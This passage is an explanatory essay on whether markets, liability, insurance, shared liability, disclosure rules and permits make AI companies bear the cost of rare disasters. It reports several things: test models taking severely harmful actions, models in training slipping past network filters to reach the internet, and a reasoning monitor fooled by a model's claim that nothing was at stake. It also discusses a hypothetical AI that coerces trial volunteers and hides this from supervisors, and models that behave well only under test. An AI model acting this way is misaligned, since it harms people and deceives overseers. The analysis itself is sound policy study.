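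In a simulated version of one such exercise, the worst of the models, Claude Mythos 5, took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these results because models may behave differently in a simulation. Still, the flaw is measurable, and Anthropic found it before it caused a great disaster.

The time it took to find a fourth incident is less reassuring. The incident dated from January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and it came to light only in August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its records and staff. Most companies would find a search of that size expensive, and nothing obliged Anthropic to publish the results.

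### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI went further and in August paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). But the problem recurred on 20 September, when an AI agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service.

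OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. In its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face break-in had been insufficient. In October, OpenAI ended internet access during frontier training altogether, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

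This is fairly good evidence that a near miss can make a company act before anyone is badly hurt. It is also evidence that the first fix can be narrow, as with Waymo's work zones.

Anthropic's delay is a different kind of case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

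A company worth $800 billion that put off all its future profits by six weeks would lose about $9 billion at a discount rate of 10%. Owners who cared only about money would accept that loss if the delay cut the chance of ruin by more than about one percentage point. Anthropic's true cost is probably far lower, because it went on selling its existing models.

### Did markets play any part?

In their published accounts, both companies attribute the changes they made after the break-ins to gaps in their own controls, not to lost customers or investors. These accounts aren't conclusive, because a company has little reason to admit that it acted out of commercial fear. But OpenAI stopped the September run before the public had heard of the incident, and Anthropic's shares weren't yet trading when it disclosed its own incident.

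Anthropic's shares were trading by the time of the November delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news of Amodei's essay, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors didn't treat the delay as a calamity. It's hard to say more, because this is one morning's movement in a newly listed share, with no adjustment for the rest of the market. The essay also proposed rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and investors might have been responding to that.

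Competition for staff may matter more than the stock market. Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job. He also objects that a company has to stay near the front of the field to have this influence, which encourages its rivals to race as well.

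Skilled researchers are scarce and can leave quickly, which gives them some of the power that customers have in the reputation theory. They also see dangers that customers can't. If a researcher leaves over a neglected risk, the company loses their skills immediately, even if no disaster occurs. But researchers often own shares in the company, and those who worry most may be the first to leave.

Fear of regulation could also have influenced these decisions. The FTC had begun investigating both companies over the summer. Regulators can impose penalties before a catastrophe because they can act on a near miss, as California did with Waymo. Both companies have also asked for rules. OpenAI has promised to work for international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop AI development. Amodei thinks the existing liability rules are not enough by themselves and wants new safety laws as well.

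A company can support a testing law out of self-interest. In the example of the three companies, one that tests alone falls $3 billion behind, but if a law makes all three test, each avoids an expected loss of $0.8 billion and none falls behind. A selfish company would also prefer a weak law to a strong one if the weak one satisfied the public.

The voluntary steps of 2026 show that some companies will give up time for safety before a disaster forces them to. But those steps depended heavily on who was in charge, and they are poor evidence that the threat of ruin motivated the companies.

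### Hiding the warning signs

Near misses are informative, but punishing companies for them could discourage disclosure. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) points out that a company that discloses a weakness risks its valuation and reputation and invites regulators to look closer, "while its silent competitors go unpunished".

A hypothetical company's records contain five near misses a year. Finding them and fixing their causes would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of ruin, a benefit worth $0.8 billion to the owners and $5 billion to society. If each disclosure costs the company $500 million in lost business and investigations, searching and disclosing everything costs $2.5 billion, so the company would do better not to look. At $100 million per disclosure, the total falls to $500 million, and the company would do better to search and report.

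The company would benefit most from searching for problems, fixing them and telling nobody. That makes its own models safer, but its rivals learn nothing. Anthropic might not have found its break-ins for months if OpenAI had kept quiet about Hugging Face. An AI company may be the only one that knows what its models did in a test, but an outside reviewer with access to the records, such as METR, makes it riskier to stay silent.

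Punishment can also lead a company to remove the sign of a danger and leave the danger in place. Cutting off the internet during tests is a good precaution, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four of its incidents. But a reckless model is still reckless when it is offline. If Anthropic had kept to its first explanation, it might have concentrated on the faulty connection and learned much less about the models' behaviour. (It had already planned more training to correct one model's conduct.)

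Monitoring has the same weakness. When Anthropic tested a new system that reads a model's written reasoning to detect trouble, the system missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A company under pressure to report fewer alarms could train its models until their reasoning looked harmless. Alarms would then fall even if the models were no safer, and outsiders who judged by the number of alarms would reward the company.

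Some dangers may produce no near misses. A model might behave well in every test and fail only when it has enough power to do great harm, or a criminal might use a model for a new kind of attack that works the first time. Weil thinks that if the worst threats are like this, liability is unlikely to deter companies enough, and he isn't sure that any politically realistic policy would do much better.

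## What could make companies bear the expected cost of rare disasters?

In the example of a $5 trillion disaster with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance, a company worth $800 billion bears at most $0.8 billion of the $5 billion in expected yearly harm, which leaves $4.2 billion uncovered. Some proposals would charge companies for this harm before a disaster happens. Others would give insurers, rivals or officials the means to stop a company from taking the risk.

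### Charging for the smaller accident

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts award punitive damages, beyond what compensates the victims, when a smaller accident reveals a much larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it tricks and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages would be $10 million. If the court found that using the system had carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would add $2 billion in punitive damages.

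For a risk that continues from year to year, the charge for each accident would have to be

uncovered expected harm per year ÷ yearly chance of a qualifying accident

If $4.2 billion a year in expected cost is uncovered and the yearly chance of a qualifying accident is 1 in 20, the company would pay 20 times $4.2 billion, or $84 billion, when such an accident happens. It would pay this about once every 20 years, which averages $4.2 billion a year.

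| Yearly chance of a qualifying accident | Charge per accident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $21 billion |
| 1 in 20 | $84 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $420 billion |
| 1 in 500 | $2.1 trillion |

An $800 billion company could pay $84 billion. But if the chance of a smaller accident is below about 1 in 190, the charge exceeds everything the company has, and the bankruptcy problem returns. In this example, the scheme works fully only if smaller accidents are at least five times as likely as the disaster. The chance used to set the charge must also account for the odds that victims sue and win. If they win only half the time, the charge doubles.

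American law is a long way from this. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the ordinary damages. He acknowledges in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that no court has based punitive damages on harm that never happened, and he thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the idea. A statute would also let companies know the rule in advance.

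A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and an estimate of 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is fair, but the size of an award depends directly on the estimate, while an official deciding whether to require a cheap safeguard can often manage with a rough one.

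The charge could also reward the wrong precautions. A safeguard that halved the chance of the smaller accident but did not make the disaster less likely or less harmful would save the company $2.1 billion a year. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. That principle is right, but the jury would have another difficult question to answer.

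Investors in start-ups object that heavy liability also deters useful products. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, argues that developers would strip out features to protect themselves and that only big companies could afford the lawsuits. The firm has money at stake, but the problem is real. Suppose a model would bring its users $10 billion of benefit beyond what they pay, earn its developer $1 billion and cause $2 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $9 billion from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion and would not release it.

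Weil answers that governments should subsidise beneficial products directly, instead of letting companies impose risks on other people as a hidden subsidy. That works if governments can tell which products deserve the money. a16z would prefer that lawmakers consider caps on damages. A cap might help a small company survive an ordinary lawsuit, but in a catastrophe it would widen the gap Weil wants to close between the harm a company causes and what it pays.

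Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection to strict liability. People's own insurance already covers many injuries, so making companies insure against the same injuries could raise total insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection matters more for everyday accidents than for a disaster too large for anyone to insure.

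### Can insurers make AI companies safer?

An insurer can charge a company in advance for the expected cost of a disaster. If a company worth $5 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $20 billion of harm, its owners expect to lose only $5 million a year, so they won't pay $8 million a year for a safeguard that halves the chance. If an insurer covered the whole harm for its expected cost of $20 million a year, the safeguard would cut the premium by $10 million, and the company would buy it. But the owners wouldn't choose to buy that policy, because they would be paying for harm they could otherwise escape through bankruptcy, so a law would have to require it.

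Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else now pays for its accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that policyholders become safer overall only when the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. He expects the biggest improvement where companies had poor incentives to begin with, which in AI means catastrophes that hurt third parties. Customers and ordinary liability already give companies some reason to prevent everyday product failures. (Trout works for a start-up that insures AI, although it did not fund the research.)

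The insurance market is far too small for the largest risks. Trout puts the most that a single company can insure at about $20 billion, or 0.4% of a $5 trillion disaster. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that much themselves, so he doubts that insurance would do much to stop them from escaping larger damages through bankruptcy. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

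Even ordinary insurance is becoming harder to get. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, and that more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from policies.

Trout's case for insuring the largest developers therefore depends on other problems, such as the race between them, founders' overconfidence, and safety research that rivals can copy for free. He would require only the leading developers to buy insurance, with at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little independence. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured, but he expects the market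 to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. So he would encourage the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the developers refused.

If the annual premium were 10% of the amount covered, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk might save the company $100 million in premiums, but it would be worth $2.5 billion to society in the $5 trillion example, so the premium alone would be a weak incentive. An insurer would have more influence if it refused to cover a company that failed an inspection, because the company could not legally operate without cover. Compulsory insurance would then work much like a permit from a private inspector.

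Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would be good inspectors (*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). For years, cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. They set premiums mostly by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. They also lacked good evidence about which precautions worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want the findings written down. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do more to help companies limit their liability than to help them reduce their risks.

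Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have begun continuously scanning their customers' systems and requiring measures such as multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer could test a model directly, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction. He also points to nuclear insurers, whose 1970s estimate of about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000.

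The nuclear example shows that insurers can price a rare danger with little data, but reactor designs change far more slowly than AI models. Trout also cites cyber insurers' profits as evidence that they price risk well, but an insurer can profit by charging everyone enough, without knowing which customers are careful. He accepts that crude prices would do little to reward precautions, but thinks they would still discourage companies from expanding too fast, because bigger operations would cost more to insure.

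Neither side thinks insurance can work without support from the law. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes nothing after an accident has nothing to insure.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for private insurers. That would help victims, but by itself it would move the cost from companies to taxpayers. Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium based on their risk. In the running example, the government would collect $4.2 billion every year, without waiting for an accident. This would make companies bear the expected cost more directly than anything else proposed here, but only if officials can estimate the risk. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the right premium would be $420 million.

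### Making rivals pay

When an American nuclear operator has an accident whose damages exceed its own insurance, every other operator must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a similar rule for AI. If a company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading AI companies would pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on how risky it was, which officials would estimate from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

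If three companies worth $800 billion each shared liability for a $5 trillion disaster, victims could collect up to $2.4 trillion, rather than the $800 billion that one company could pay. That would still cover less than half the harm. Weil argues more generally that sharing liability raises the largest payable sum less than tenfold.

The rule would have a larger effect on how the companies treated each other. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the disaster each year, each would expect to lose $0.8 billion a year from each rival's risk as well as from its own. It would pay up to $0.4 billion a year to halve one rival's risk, such as by sharing safety research or paying for inspections. Without the rule, it would pay only to avoid the damage a rival's disaster might do to the industry's reputation.

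A company's incentive to reduce its own risk would hardly change, because its own loss would still be capped. In the earlier race example, a company gained $3 billion by skipping tests and added only $0.8 billion to its own expected loss, so it would still want to skip them. But its two rivals would each lose another $0.8 billion, so they would have more reason to agree on testing and to check that everyone complied.

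Friedman considers the worry that companies would take more risks if rivals shared the cost of a disaster. His main answer is that rivals would owe nothing until the company responsible had paid all it could. He would allow exceptions, in case a company close to an important safety discovery was worth keeping in business, but each exception would weaken that company's incentive to avoid disasters.

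A harder problem is that all the companies would have a reason to help the one responsible avoid blame. Rivals who would owe hundreds of billions of dollars if victims won in court might keep quiet about what their inspectors had found. The formula could also fail to reward safety, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size. A company that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before. A disaster on this scale would also ruin careful companies along with the careless one, which might leave no experienced developer to repair the damage.

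### Does publicity change what companies do?

Disclosure rules cost less than any of these schemes and don't require anyone to put a price on a catastrophe. Two studies suggest that publicity can change conduct when it lets people compare companies.

Since 2010, American companies with listed shares have had to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports, although the mine safety regulator already published the same records online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to report to investors. Violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. Reporting already public records to investors therefore seems to have made mines safer with little loss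 of productivity. The law followed an explosion that killed 29 miners, so some listed owners may also have been reacting to the explosion.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up a 2018 test of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The 2018 test named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and found error rates of up to about 35% for darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for these women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, still had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. With only five companies, the difference could have other causes, and a company can tune its software to a public test. Still, the test linked a statistical harm to specific companies, and those companies quickly reduced it.

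Both studies concern failures that happen often enough to count, so a comparable rule for AI disasters would have to cover near misses.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe by deceiving its developer to escape controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its records injured nobody, so the law probably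 did not require the company to report them.

Customers and investors can't see the California reports, which the law exempts from public-records requests. The emergency services office may share them with the governor, legislators and federal officials, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If disclosing an incident would cost a company $100 million in lost business, a $1 million fine would not persuade it to report.

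The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. Since August 2025, companies whose general-purpose models could pose risks to society as a whole have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national regulators. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue for violations. A serious incident is one that led to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Companies again mostly don't have to report near misses, and officials must keep business secrets confidential. The Act has a separate reporting duty for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and medicine, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems by up to 16 months.

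These duties inform only officials, so they can't produce the kind of public comparison that seems to have changed mining and facial analysis. However, one reason to keep reports private is that people stop volunteering information if it leads to a fine. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) looked at nine dangerous industries and found that few reporting systems both help people learn from mistakes and punish those responsible. The US aviation regulator handles this conflict by running at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for different groups of workers, separately from enforcement.

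CSIS wants a federal AI incident database modelled on aviation's, and a16z would protect companies from liability for what they promptly report to an agency. Such protection is hard to reconcile with Weil's damages. A company that might owe $84 billion for an accident that reveals a larger risk has a very strong reason to hide it. One compromise would be to publish serious accidents with the company's name, keep voluntary reports of near misses confidential, and punish companies heavily for hiding either.

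### Permission to operate

A regulator that controls a permit can act before anyone is hurt and without proving damages, as California did when it kept Waymo off its freeways. This power also avoids the bankruptcy problem. In the $5 trillion example, the company's owners would reject a safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk. But if a regulator made the safeguard a condition of selling a model that earns $10 billion a year, the owners would pay for it to keep those earnings.

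But the regulator has to know which safeguards to demand. A transport agency can count how often a robotaxi enters a closed road. An agency that oversees general AI models would need records of failed tests and near misses, access to unreleased models, and staff who could judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It would also need to say in advance what evidence would persuade it to lift a restriction. Even then, officials can't recall a model once the public can download it.

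Weil prefers liability partly because regulators know less than the companies do. He thinks regulators can enforce established precautions but would struggle to make companies invent better ones, and that some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. This argument is strongest where nobody yet knows how to make a model safe, and weaker for known precautions that a regulator could require, such as keeping models offline during dangerous tests.

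Some governments can already restrict chatbots and general-purpose AI models. Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in 2023. China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment that focuses heavily on political content before launch. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

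The United States has no general permit requirement for AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, but it doesn't let the state stop a release. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and the other measures Anthropic had supported "are not enough".

In June 2026 the federal government nevertheless used export controls, which normally limit what companies can sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's order that month called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licence requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration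 was refusing to release details of the framework. A company that doesn't know what officials want may delay a release or try to please them, but it can't tell which safeguards would keep its model on sale.
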